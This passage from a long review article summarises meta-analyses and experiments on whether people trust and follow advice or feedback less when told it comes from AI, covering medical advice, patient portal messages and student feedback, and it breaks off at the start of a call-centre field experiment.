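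The pooled evidence for uniqueness neglect is suggestive. Zehnle and colleagues found an average *d* of −0.13 when the AI took account of people's uniqueness and −0.24 when it didn't, a difference that is in the expected direction but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). *The dark side of artificial intelligence in marketing*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies with 19,503 participants, links uniqueness neglect and other concerns, such as privacy, to lower trust and satisfaction and fewer purchases. This suggests that uniqueness neglect matters when people feel it, but it doesn't show how often AI advice makes them feel that way.

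### The human alternative and the AI's role

The choice of human comparison explains more. The forecasting experiments couldn't show how much it matters that the human alternative is an expert. Zehnle and colleagues could compare many more studies, and they found no aversion at all when the human was not an expert:

| Feature of the study | Average *d* | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Human alternative is an expert | −0.27 | 355 |
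| Human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 | 83 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 | 351 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 | 86 |
| Each participant responds to both sources | −0.38 | 47 |
| Each participant responds to one source | −0.19 | 393 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but they come from separate analyses, so some may partly reflect one another. About four in five effect sizes involved a human expert, so the overall average mostly measures how AI compares with experts. That is the right comparison for a patient who would otherwise see a doctor, but not for someone who would otherwise ask a friend.

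An AI's autonomy matters for the same reason that people in the forecasting experiments wanted to adjust a model's answers. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 participants, and separated AI that gives non-binding advice from AI that carries out decisions with little or no human involvement. Acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower for AI that carries out decisions, after adjusting for other features of the studies. Because 153 of the 287 effect sizes concerned that kind of AI, the overall average probably overstates resistance to advice.

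The last two rows of the table are directly relevant to labels because people usually read one labelled message on its own. Aversion was about half as large in studies where participants did the same, and Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation in those studies. But Li and colleagues found almost no difference between the two designs.

Moral objections also show up in the pooled results. Zehnle and colleagues found stronger aversion in law and public safety (−0.45) and social welfare (−0.40) than in operations and management (−0.12). Li and colleagues found that acceptance was about 0.2 standard deviations lower for tasks that involved moral judgment, and lower by about the same amount for tasks that involved sensitive personal data. They did not detect a difference in acceptance based on whether the outcome could harm people other than the user.

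### Judging advice and having to decide

In *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, Jin, Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict to what researchers ask participants to do. Bystanders only evaluate what an AI or a human produced, while decision-makers must accept or reject a recommendation. Across the studies they pooled, decision-makers generally preferred human advice, and bystanders showed no significant preference. The American Marketing Association's summary of the paper, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, gives health plans as an example. People rate an AI's plan as highly as a human's, but are more likely to adopt the plan if a human recommends it.

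The idea that having to decide turns people against AI seems to contradict experiments in which an AI label or a warning lowers people's ratings but doesn't change their behaviour. If the idea were right, we would expect the label or warning to change their behaviour but not their ratings.

The findings differ partly because many researchers count a stated intention to adopt a plan as behaviour. Li and colleagues, for example, define behavioural acceptance to include intentions as well as actual use, and they classified 280 of their 287 effect sizes as coming from hypothetical scenarios. If the decisions that Jin and colleagues pooled are similar, their result is mostly about what people say they will do, and it conflicts much less with experiments that measure whether people revise an estimate or change their view on a policy.

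The two kinds of research may also measure different effects. False-label experiments hold the text constant, so they isolate the disclosure effect. When bystanders compare an AI's text with a human's, their ratings may reflect the deployment effect as well. Suppose that readers who don't know who wrote each plan rate an AI's health plan 0.2 standard deviations above a doctor's, and that an AI label lowers its rating by 0.2. The two plans would tie if both were labeled honestly, but a false-label experiment on the AI's plan would show the full loss of 0.2.

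The preference for human advice may be hard to detect in many online experiments because the decisions have little personal relevance to participants. Jin and colleagues found that the preference was weaker when a decision felt psychologically distant, for instance because it mattered little to the person making it. Guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph is more distant than choosing your own medical treatment. Uniqueness neglect would also predict a weaker preference in such tasks, since an AI can't overlook what is special about you when its advice is about someone else.

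The other meta-analyses don't settle whether people respond worse to AI in behaviour than in attitudes:

- Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.
- Li and colleagues found similar averages, −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour. After adjusting for other features of the studies, behavioural acceptance was 0.27 lower.
- Zehnle and colleagues found a smaller average for behavioural measures (−0.14) than for other measures (−0.23), but the difference was not statistically significant.

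Zehnle and colleagues classified 131 effect sizes as behavioural responses in a broad sense, with an average of −0.22, but only 67 as behavioural measures, with an average of −0.14. The gap is small and the two groups may overlap, but it is what one would expect if people who say they would avoid AI are somewhat less likely to avoid it in practice. The team also reports that aversion shrinks overall as studies become more realistic, though the individual features of realism don't show this consistently. Aversion was slightly smaller in studies with real incentives and slightly larger in field settings, and neither difference was significant.

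### Robots, software and unpublished results

An average over all "AI" combines technologies that have little in common. The articles Qin and colleagues pooled include experiments on restaurant robots, self-driving cars, machine-written news and automated job interviews, alongside judge-advisor experiments. Many of these experiments involve no advice, and a passenger's unease in a driverless car is weak evidence of whether someone will follow pension advice labelled as AI-written.

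Mixing technologies may matter because people seem to respond differently to robots and algorithms, but the meta-analyses disagree about which people view more favorably. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to robots, with an average *d* of −0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms and −0.22 for AI assistants. Neither result is secure, because they conflict and Zehnle and colleagues' robot average is based on just 13 effect sizes.

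Little of this evidence concerns language models. Qin and colleagues list articles from 2000 to 2022, and Zehnle and colleagues pool articles from 2002 to 2023. Only 37 of Li and colleagues' effect sizes concern general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. People accepted general-purpose systems more readily than specialised ones, by 0.28 standard deviations after adjustment. The pooled average for "AI" is therefore not, on its own, a good estimate of how readers respond to a chatbot's label.

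Publication bias may also distort the findings, because journals may prefer a striking result in either direction to a null one. In Qin and colleagues' data, when personal treatment seemed necessary, published studies reported more aversion than unpublished ones if AI seemed less capable, and less aversion if it seemed capable. There was no significant sign of bias when AI seemed less capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. Because the distortions run in both directions, the overall result can't be corrected simply.

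Li and colleagues report minimal publication bias, but they included only published work from outlets in the top half of their fields by impact factor. They tested for gaps and odd patterns among published results, so they couldn't check directly whether unpublished studies had found something else.

### Is the reluctance shrinking?

Aversion to AI advice has probably weakened. Li and colleagues found a small average reluctance (*d* = −0.15), with acceptance rising by 0.02 standard deviations per year of publication. At that pace, a reluctance of 0.15 would disappear in seven or eight years. The estimate adjusts for the type of task, the AI's role and many other features, so a shift in research toward topics where people accept AI more readily doesn't fully explain the trend, at least to the extent that those features capture the shift.

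Zehnle and colleagues found a larger shift, and their results show which responses have changed:

| Publication period | All responses | Judgments such as competence | Feelings | Behavioural responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

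The early rows rest on only 14 effect sizes before 2010 and 29 from 2010 to 2014. The change after 2019 is better supported. By then people judged AI about as competent as humans on average, but they still felt somewhat less positive toward it, and their behaviour toward it remained less favourable. Perceived capability alone is unlikely to explain this, because if people avoided AI only because they thought it was worse, they should have stopped avoiding it once they no longer thought so. A continuing wish for personal treatment or control would fit better.

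More recent meta-analyses still find that customers, on average, respond less favourably to AI and other automated agents. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, pooled 468 effect sizes from 95 articles on AI agents. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, compared reactions to automated agents with reactions to human ones.

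Recently published analyses can still rely on older data. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) drew on 327 studies with 281,954 participants, but its data run from 2000 to 2023. These three analyses also concern customer service, where a customer may want a refund rather than advice.

Even a shrinking average effect can hide situations where people prefer AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found that tourists' aversion to AI weakened or reversed in very embarrassing situations, where it helps that an AI won't judge them. Someone with an awkward medical or personal question might welcome an AI label for the same reason, although tourists' reactions are only indirect evidence of that.

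### What reduces aversion

Researchers can also reduce aversion. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to do this. The average improvement was 0.23 standard deviations, slightly larger than the average aversion that either Li and colleagues or Zehnle and colleagues found. But subtracting one average from the other would be misleading, because researchers tend to test remedies where they expect aversion to be a problem.

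Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest further research on telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and on describing the task in more objective terms. The second approach draws on the same idea as Castelo and colleagues' account, which is one reason to keep considering that account despite the weak pooled comparison.

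These results suggest that the wording around an AI label could matter as much as the label itself. For example, a notice saying that an AI wrote the advice and that most earlier readers found it useful would probably make people more willing to follow the advice, including when it was wrong.

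## Do patients follow medical advice less when they are told that AI was involved?

People say they would be somewhat less willing to follow medical advice labelled as coming from an AI. The drop is smaller, and sometimes too small to detect, when a doctor uses AI but still makes the decision. Whether patients actually follow the advice less is unknown. No researchers appear to have told a random half of a trial's patients that AI was involved and then recorded whether patients attended an appointment, went for screening or took a drug.

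### The same answers under three labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people. Each person read four short online exchanges in which someone asked a medical question and got an answer. The questions were about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but a third were told that a doctor had written them, a third that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had worked together. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited and checked them, so only the combined label was true.

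In the first experiment, people rated the answers 0.27 standard deviations less empathetic and 0.28 less reliable under the AI label than under the doctor label, but found them equally easy to understand under every label. The second experiment, with a sample of 1,230 people that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, also asked how willing they were to follow the advice. Both labels that mentioned AI lowered willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

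In the first experiment, people rated advice labeled as coming from both an AI and a doctor no higher for empathy or reliability than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone. The label's wording may be part of the reason. In the second experiment, it described a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor revised and supplemented, which makes the AI the author and the doctor its editor. This differs from a patient's own doctor consulting an AI.

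At the end of the second experiment, participants could click a button to save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The label made no detectable difference to how many did. The link was saved by 19.3 percent of people after the doctor label, 18.5 percent after the AI label and 22.9 percent after the combined label. With 410 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap between doctor and AI is about plus or minus five percentage points. If the AI label had reduced link-saving as strongly as it reduced willingness to follow the advice, about 12 percent of the AI group would have saved the link, so the result is evidence against an effect of that size.

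But saving a link doesn't show that someone would follow medical advice. The link led to the service, not to a colonoscopy or a plan for giving up smoking. Someone might save it out of curiosity about a medical chatbot whose advice they wouldn't follow, and someone who fully accepted the doctor's answer might not save it because they had no more questions. Saving the link is closer to choosing an adviser, and in the forecasting experiments people's preferences between advisers didn't predict how far the advice moved them. Nobody in the medical experiment had advice of their own to follow, because all the questions came from other people. Reis and colleagues treat the clicks as a sign of interest in AI tools and don't infer that people would do what the tools recommend.

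### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

The penalty for an AI label looks modest compared with the effect of the advice itself. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to read advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One scenario was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and another was about chest discomfort. In each scenario, some people read advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting down on saturated fat, and others read accurate advice that didn't, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates.

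Participants then rated whether the patient should take the advice, on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Ratings averaged 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Advice that fitted expectations averaged 3.40 and advice that didn't averaged 3.12, a wider gap than between the human and either AI. Surprising advice lowered ratings by about the same amount for all three sources.

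People objected to surprising advice much more in the chest-pain scenario, where it lowered scores by 0.41 points, than in the cholesterol scenario, where it lowered them by 0.16. Landrum and colleagues attribute this to the higher stakes. Caution is another possible reason. In the chest-pain scenario, the expected advice was to seek emergency care and the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, so readers may have preferred the safer option regardless of how intuitive they found the advice.

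Describing the AI as a medical specialist gave it no advantage over a general chatbot. However, the more people believed, for example, that they understood their own health better than most doctors do, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, although the correlation was weak (0.18). Their ratings of the human nurse tended to go the other way. An AI label could therefore make advice more acceptable to some of the people least inclined to listen to a clinician. The experiment can't confirm this because it asked participants whether a patient should take the advice, not whether they would take it themselves.

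### Replies that AI drafts for doctors

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and health systems have begun to use language models to draft the replies. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested such replies on 1,455 members of an advisory panel at Duke University's health system, made up almost entirely of current or former patients. Participants read about a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Each reply was written by either a language model or a team of doctors, and was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human or left unlabelled.

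Because the researchers varied the author and the label independently, they could separate the effect of using AI from the effect of disclosing it. On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors', and felt 0.43 points more cared for. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The researchers didn't detect a difference in the label's effect depending on who had really written the reply, so the two effects can be added. Satisfaction would be about 0.17 points higher with an honestly labelled AI reply than with an honestly labelled human one.

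The negative effect of the AI label was about as large for a repeat prescription as for a possible cancer, although the researchers had expected people to mind AI more when the subject was serious. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports the same opposing effects in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted health information written by AI more than information written by human professionals, but they trusted information labelled as human-written more than information labelled as AI-written.

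Ratings of satisfaction and trust don't measure whether patients follow advice. The Duke experiment also presented the AI's drafts almost unchanged, which is unusual in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. A truthful label on an edited message would have to disclose that both the clinician and the AI contributed. When Cavalier and colleagues asked panel members to rank five possible notices, a third gave the top rank to one that named the doctor as the writer "with the support of automated tools" and didn't mention AI.

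### Doctors who use AI to decide

Most AI in medicine gives the doctor a risk score or marks a suspicious area on a scan, and the doctor makes the recommendation to the patient. Soellner and Koenigstorfer (2021), in *Compliance with medical recommendations depending on the use of artificial intelligence*, asked 452 Americans to imagine receiving a treatment recommendation after a skin cancer diagnosis. People were more willing to follow a doctor, with or without AI, than an AI acting alone. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* found that people expected to follow treatment from a doctor most closely, from a doctor with AI less closely, and from an AI alone least closely. The differences were very large, but the same people rated all three, and direct comparison tends to exaggerate aversion to AI.

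*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with risk calculators, which doctors have long used and which apply simple arithmetic to facts such as age and smoking. If patients dislike AI because it is a tool, they should dislike calculators too. The team asked 1,185 American adults about six decisions: a lung biopsy, a colonoscopy, treatment for a relative's sepsis, a psychiatric evaluation, a vaccination, and going home from the emergency room with a low-risk heart problem. Each person saw two recommendations from a doctor alone, two from a doctor with a risk calculator, and two from a doctor with AI.

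The researchers report odds ratios, where the odds of acting are the number of people who say they are likely to act divided by the number who say they are unlikely to. The odds of acting on a recommendation were 0.84 times as high with AI as with a calculator (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.99), and the odds of trusting it were 0.59 times as high (0.50 to 0.69). For example, if 80 percent of people with a definite view would act on a recommendation from a doctor with a calculator, and 80 percent would trust it, these ratios imply that with AI about 77 percent would act on it and 70 percent would trust it.

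Compared with a doctor who used no tool, AI made even less difference to what people intended to do. The odds of following the unaided doctor's recommendation were 0.88 times those for the doctor with a calculator, very close to the 0.84 for the doctor with AI. But people trusted the unaided doctor most, with odds 1.35 times those for the doctor with a calculator. If 80 percent of people would trust a doctor working alone and 80 percent would follow the recommendation, the study's odds ratios imply that about 64 percent would trust the doctor with AI and 79 percent would still follow the recommendation.

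The survey's definitions may have lowered the AI's figures. Before seeing any scenario, participants read that risk calculators "can easily explain how they get to the risk prediction", whereas AI "cannot always explain the rules it used", and had to confirm that they had understood. People who saw both tools in turn would almost certainly have noticed the contrast. Rossi and colleagues concede that the definitions probably influenced the results. Everyone read the same definitions, so it's impossible to say by how much, and the odds ratios of 0.84 and 0.59 are best read as the effect of AI described as hard to explain.

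The doctor's recommendation affected people's intentions far more than the tool did. The odds that people intended to act on the advice were 0.24 times as high for the heart problem, where the doctor advised going home, as for sepsis, where the doctor advised treatment. As in the chest-pain result, people were more willing to follow advice to do something about a possible danger.

### How the doctor uses the AI

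*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 489 and 570 people in Germany, that varied what the AI did for the doctor. Participants imagined themselves as eye patients in four consultations. In some versions the AI only highlighted features of the retinal images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output straight away or formed an opinion first.

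| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision (1–7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen straight away | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen straight away | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

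Participants trusted a doctor who saw an AI's suggested diagnosis straight away less than a doctor who didn't use AI, but they weren't significantly less willing to follow the advice in either experiment. The loss of trust disappeared when the doctor formed an opinion before seeing the AI's diagnosis. When the AI highlighted features, trust rose in the second experiment but not in the first. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong diagnosis from the AI would sway the doctor, and several asked for the AI to give an independent second opinion.

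Schaffernak and colleagues offer two reasons why willingness changed less than trust. Every scenario ended with a worrying finding, so people may have followed the advice to be safe, even when they felt uneasy about how the doctor reached it. Most people also rated their willingness high, which left little room for a difference to appear. A patient who doubts the AI can also rely on the doctor who approved its suggestion.

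AI use seems to matter more when people are still choosing a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, compared with 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* reports that people were most inclined to seek help from a doctor who explicitly renounced AI.

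An advertisement gives readers little other information, so a single mention of AI influences them more than it would in a consultation. The result is still relevant to whether patients follow medical advice, because a patient who never books an appointment receives none.

### Healthy volunteers and real patients

These experiments may not show how patients would behave, because most participants weren't ill. The average age in the German experiments was about 25, yet two of the four scenarios involved eye diseases that are more common in older people. Real patients have symptoms, fears and often a doctor they have known for years. *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking* suggests that higher personal stakes would strengthen their preference for a human. A long relationship with a doctor could weaken that preference, since patients might accept whatever tools the doctor chooses.

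Studies of patients give some support to the second possibility. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most participants said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some would see it as a sign of keeping up to date. Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* disagreed about whether they needed to know about the use of AI. One compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools don't interest the customer, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

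Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians*, surveyed 110 men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer rather than treating it. Median trust was 8 out of 10 for urologists and 6 for AI. When asked to imagine that an AI recommended treatment, only five men rejected the recommendation outright, but none would have accepted it without checking. Most would have considered it and then consulted their doctor or done their own research. Considering a recommendation is weak evidence of willingness to follow it, and doctors would still have much of the influence over the decision. The men were readers of patient newsletters and forums, and only about one subscriber in twenty responded.

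The best reply to the objection is that these studies can't replace the experiments, because patients who predict that AI wouldn't bother them may be wrong about what influences them. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing randomly assigned groups. The Duke experiment also partly answers the objection about who took part, because it randomly assigned labels to a panel made up almost entirely of patients and still found a small penalty. Its messages were hypothetical, though, so the objection about what was at stake remains.

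Patients may also be less likely to notice an AI label than the people counted in these experiments. Reis and colleagues excluded the 9.4 percent of recruits in their second experiment who couldn't name the stated author, and Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who failed a similar check. Their estimates therefore apply to people who noticed the label, and the average effect would be smaller if many patients overlooked a notice at the foot of a portal message.

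### Attendance, screening and treatment

Several studies have recorded what patients did after an AI took part in their care, but they compared whole services rather than isolating the effect of telling patients that AI was involved. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes the RAIDERS trial in Rwanda, in which an AI screened people with diabetes for eye damage. Researchers randomly assigned the 275 people who needed a referral to hear the AI's result immediately or wait for a human to grade their images. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5 percent took up the referral, compared with 39.6 percent of those who waited.

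Follow-up probably improved after AI screening because the results came faster. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* attributes the improvement to the immediate result, which lets staff counsel and refer patients while they are still in the clinic. The trial can't show whether patients minded that the result came from an AI, but any reluctance was too weak to cancel the benefit of the faster service. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a pilot in Northern Ontario in which 76 percent of patients whose disease needed referral attended an eye appointment after AI screening, but the pilot had no comparison group.

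Longer programmes also give no sign that patients abandon an AI. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* includes a 2025 trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues that assigned 368 people to a diabetes prevention programme led by either an AI app or human coaches. In the AI group, 93.4 percent started the programme and 63.9 percent completed it, compared with 82.7 and 50.3 percent in the human group. About one in eight people in each group met a combined target for weight loss and exercise. The app was available at any hour, while the coaches began with 16 weekly sessions, so the app's convenience could easily have masked any dislike of AI.

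AI can also reduce adherence for reasons unrelated to labels. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which some patients could use a chatbot before seeing their doctor. Their doctors reported adherence 5.7 percentage points lower than other doctors did. The chatbot was a competing source of advice, and the patients knew they were using AI.

None of these studies isolates the effect of disclosure. A health system that already sends AI-drafted screening invitations could do so by adding a notice of AI involvement to a random selection of them, keeping the text otherwise the same, and comparing attendance. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on AI in health communication, calls for randomised trials of AI-supported communication that measure trust, adherence and outcomes, and for research on how disclosure changes trust over time.

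Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Rwandan one, which had 275 patients in all. If half of patients attend after an invitation without a notice, and the notice lowers attendance by three percentage points, researchers would need more than 4,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

Until a trial measures how disclosure affects what real patients do, a hospital can't justify hiding AI involvement by claiming that disclosure makes patients ignore advice, nor can it promise that disclosure is harmless. The effect could be smaller than studies of hypothetical scenarios suggest, because travel, cost and symptoms also affect whether people attend appointments. It could be larger for a drug taken daily for years, since a patient who trusts the prescription slightly less could stop on any day.

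## Do students and employees act less on feedback that they are told comes from AI?

Employees probably act somewhat less on feedback when they are told it comes from AI. In a month-long field experiment at a call centre, employees whose daily feedback was labelled as coming from AI collected about 5 percent less money than those whose feedback was labelled as a manager's. Students often rate feedback lower when it has an AI label, but it is less clear whether they put less work into revising. Experiments have had mixed results, and the largest found no difference.

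The lower ratings predate chatbots. Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to assessment feedback*, attributed identical comments on essays to an instructor or a computer. College students rated the comments as more accurate when they believed an instructor had written them, according to *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026). Researchers can't use weight of advice to measure whether people act on feedback, because the reader has no number to move toward. They instead measure revisions, time spent or mistakes that disappear, all of which are imperfect signs that someone acted on the feedback.

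### Perceived investment

In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* (2026), 282 US college students read the same feedback message, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human instructor. Students who saw the human label found the message more useful, more personally relevant and easier to act on, and thought more investment had gone into it. But the label did not significantly affect how much students engaged with the revision task.

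If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. It would almost certainly have detected a large loss of effort but might have missed a small one. The students who said that human feedback was easier to act on showed no detectable tendency to act on it more.

Perceived investment is the reader's sense of how much time, thought and care the writer put in. In the statistical analysis, it accounted for the differences in usefulness and actionability ratings, while students' opinions of AI's competence did not. This is a little surprising, because the framework Qin and colleagues proposed gives perceived capability a central place. But a student can think an AI competent and still value its comments less because nobody had to read her essay. If so, a label stating how accurate the AI is would do little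 to raise the ratings.

The experiment randomised the label but only measured perceived investment. Liking the feedback may have led students to credit its writer with more care, which would produce much the same statistics. A cleaner test would keep the author fixed and vary the investment, for instance by telling students that an instructor had spent two minutes or twenty on the comments. The higher ratings didn't lead to more revision, so making an AI's feedback seem more caring might not either.

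### Time spent on a coding tutorial

Morris and Maes found nearly the opposite pattern in a pilot study of 25 adults, about half of whom had never written code. The participants worked through a four-module online tutorial on writing programs that draw pictures. After each module they submitted their code, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 commented on its technical and creative sides. One group saw the comments under a heading that identified them as AI-generated. The other saw them under the name of a fictional teaching assistant, Cass.

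The two groups rated the comments as equally helpful, at a little over 4 out of 5. But on the module about colour, people who believed the comments came from a teaching assistant worked for an average of 18.9 minutes, compared with 7.0 minutes in the AI group. On the module about interaction, the averages were 16.4 and 8.9 minutes. Both modules came after the first round of feedback, when one would expect a belief about the reviewer to start to matter.

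With 25 people, though, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19 minutes for the gap on the colour module. In groups this small, a difference has to exceed about 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so significant differences tend to exaggerate the true effect. The gap in time over the whole tutorial was only about half a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. The difference in how often people ran their code, on average 69 times with the teaching assistant and 45 with the AI, could also easily be chance.

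The pilot also confounds the label with the waiting time. The AI's comments appeared within five seconds, whereas the teaching assistant's took about two minutes, during which the screen showed that she was reviewing the code. If the clock kept running, the wait would account for about two of the twelve extra minutes on the colour module. Its indirect effects could be larger, because learners could use the time to reread the code and think of something to try, and a slower tutorial may encourage slower work. The wait may also have suggested to learners that somebody was spending two minutes on their program.

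Morris and Maes included the delay to make the assistant believable, and human feedback does take longer in practice. The pilot therefore fairly compares two realistic experiences, but it is a poor measure of the label's effect. A third group that received AI feedback after a two-minute delay would separate the effect of the label from that of the delay.

The researchers' explanation is social presence, the feeling that another person is paying attention. In the teaching-assistant group, people who thought the feedback was genuine rated it higher (a correlation of 0.65), while in the AI group ratings depended mostly on how much people already trusted AI. This resembles the finding about perceived investment. But perceived genuineness also correlated weakly with ratings in the AI group (0.22), and in groups of this size chance could easily produce the gap between the two correlations.

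### More revisions under the AI label

A third false-label experiment, *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, found a behavioural difference in the other direction. All 52 participants, who were advanced learners of Chinese as a second language, received the same AI-written feedback on an essay. Those who believed it came from an AI made significantly more revisions than those who believed it came from an experienced teacher (*p* = 0.017), and the difference was clearest in the number of replacements.

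Ratings were higher on all seven scales when feedback was labeled as coming from a teacher, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish a bias against AI feedback, although the study presents them as evidence of one.

The study suggests that the extra revisions might reflect relief at not being judged and a greater sense of freedom. The experiment with 282 students doesn't support this idea, because its labels didn't significantly change how judged the students felt. It's also unclear whether more revisions mean more uptake. A learner who trusts a teacher may make the few changes that matter, while one who is unsure about an AI may try several alternatives. The researchers coded the type and number of revisions, but a count can't show whether the essays improved.

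| Participants | Ratings under the AI label | Behaviour under the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 282 US college students | Lower | No significant difference in revision |
| 25 adults learning to code | The same | Much less time on two modules |
| 52 learners of Chinese | Lower, but not significantly | More revisions |

The ratings would not have predicted the behaviour in any of these experiments. The result from the 282 students deserves the most weight, partly because of its sample size and partly because the pilot combined its label with a delay. It suggests that an AI label on a single piece of feedback has at most a small effect on how much students revise.

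### Courses in which students didn't know the author

Trials in real courses have also compared AI and human feedback, and what they can show about the effect of labels depends on what the students knew about who or what wrote the feedback.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Each student's teaching assistant wrote comments unaided on one essay, and on another could adopt, edit or ignore comments drafted by an AI tool. Students' revisions were half a standard deviation better when the teaching assistant had the tool, but the students did no better on a later test.

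The students knew that the assistants used an AI tool, but every comment arrived under the assistant's name, with no label to show which ones the tool had suggested. The trial therefore measures the deployment effect. About half of the comments that assistants wrote with the tool began as AI suggestions, and students evidently made good use of them despite knowing that the assistants used AI. The trial can't show whether students would have revised more if they hadn't known about the tool, or less if each comment had carried a label.

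In *Man vs Machine*, Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov (2024) gave 110 economics students at a London university feedback from an instructor, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4. The information sheet said that the feedback would come from a human or a machine and that students wouldn't know which. Students who received ChatGPT 4's feedback did about as well on their next assignment as those who received the instructor's, although the margin of error was nearly 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

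This is another deployment effect, measured among students who were all equally unsure who had written their feedback. Anyone inclined to discount AI feedback had a reason to discount all the comments a little, including the instructor's. The result is therefore better evidence of the quality of ChatGPT 4's comments than of how students would treat those comments if they were accurately labeled as AI-written.

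Across all assignments in the trial, only 70 percent of students opened their feedback. The two AI groups opened later feedback 11 or 12 percentage points less often than the human group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and no label could have caused it because the feedback had none. A label inside the document can only affect students who open it. If 70 percent of students opened the document and the label stopped one in ten of them from revising, it would affect 7 percent of the class. A label that students see before they open the file might also influence whether they open it.

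### The call-centre experiment

The best evidence on behaviour comes from the month-long experiment by Tong and colleagues at a large financial services company in Asia. The 265 employees worked in a call centre, phoning borrowers whose payments were more than 15 days late. They were aged 18 to 22, had joined recently and were still on probation. Each made 100 calls a day to a randomly assigned list of borrowers, and the outcome was how much money they collected.

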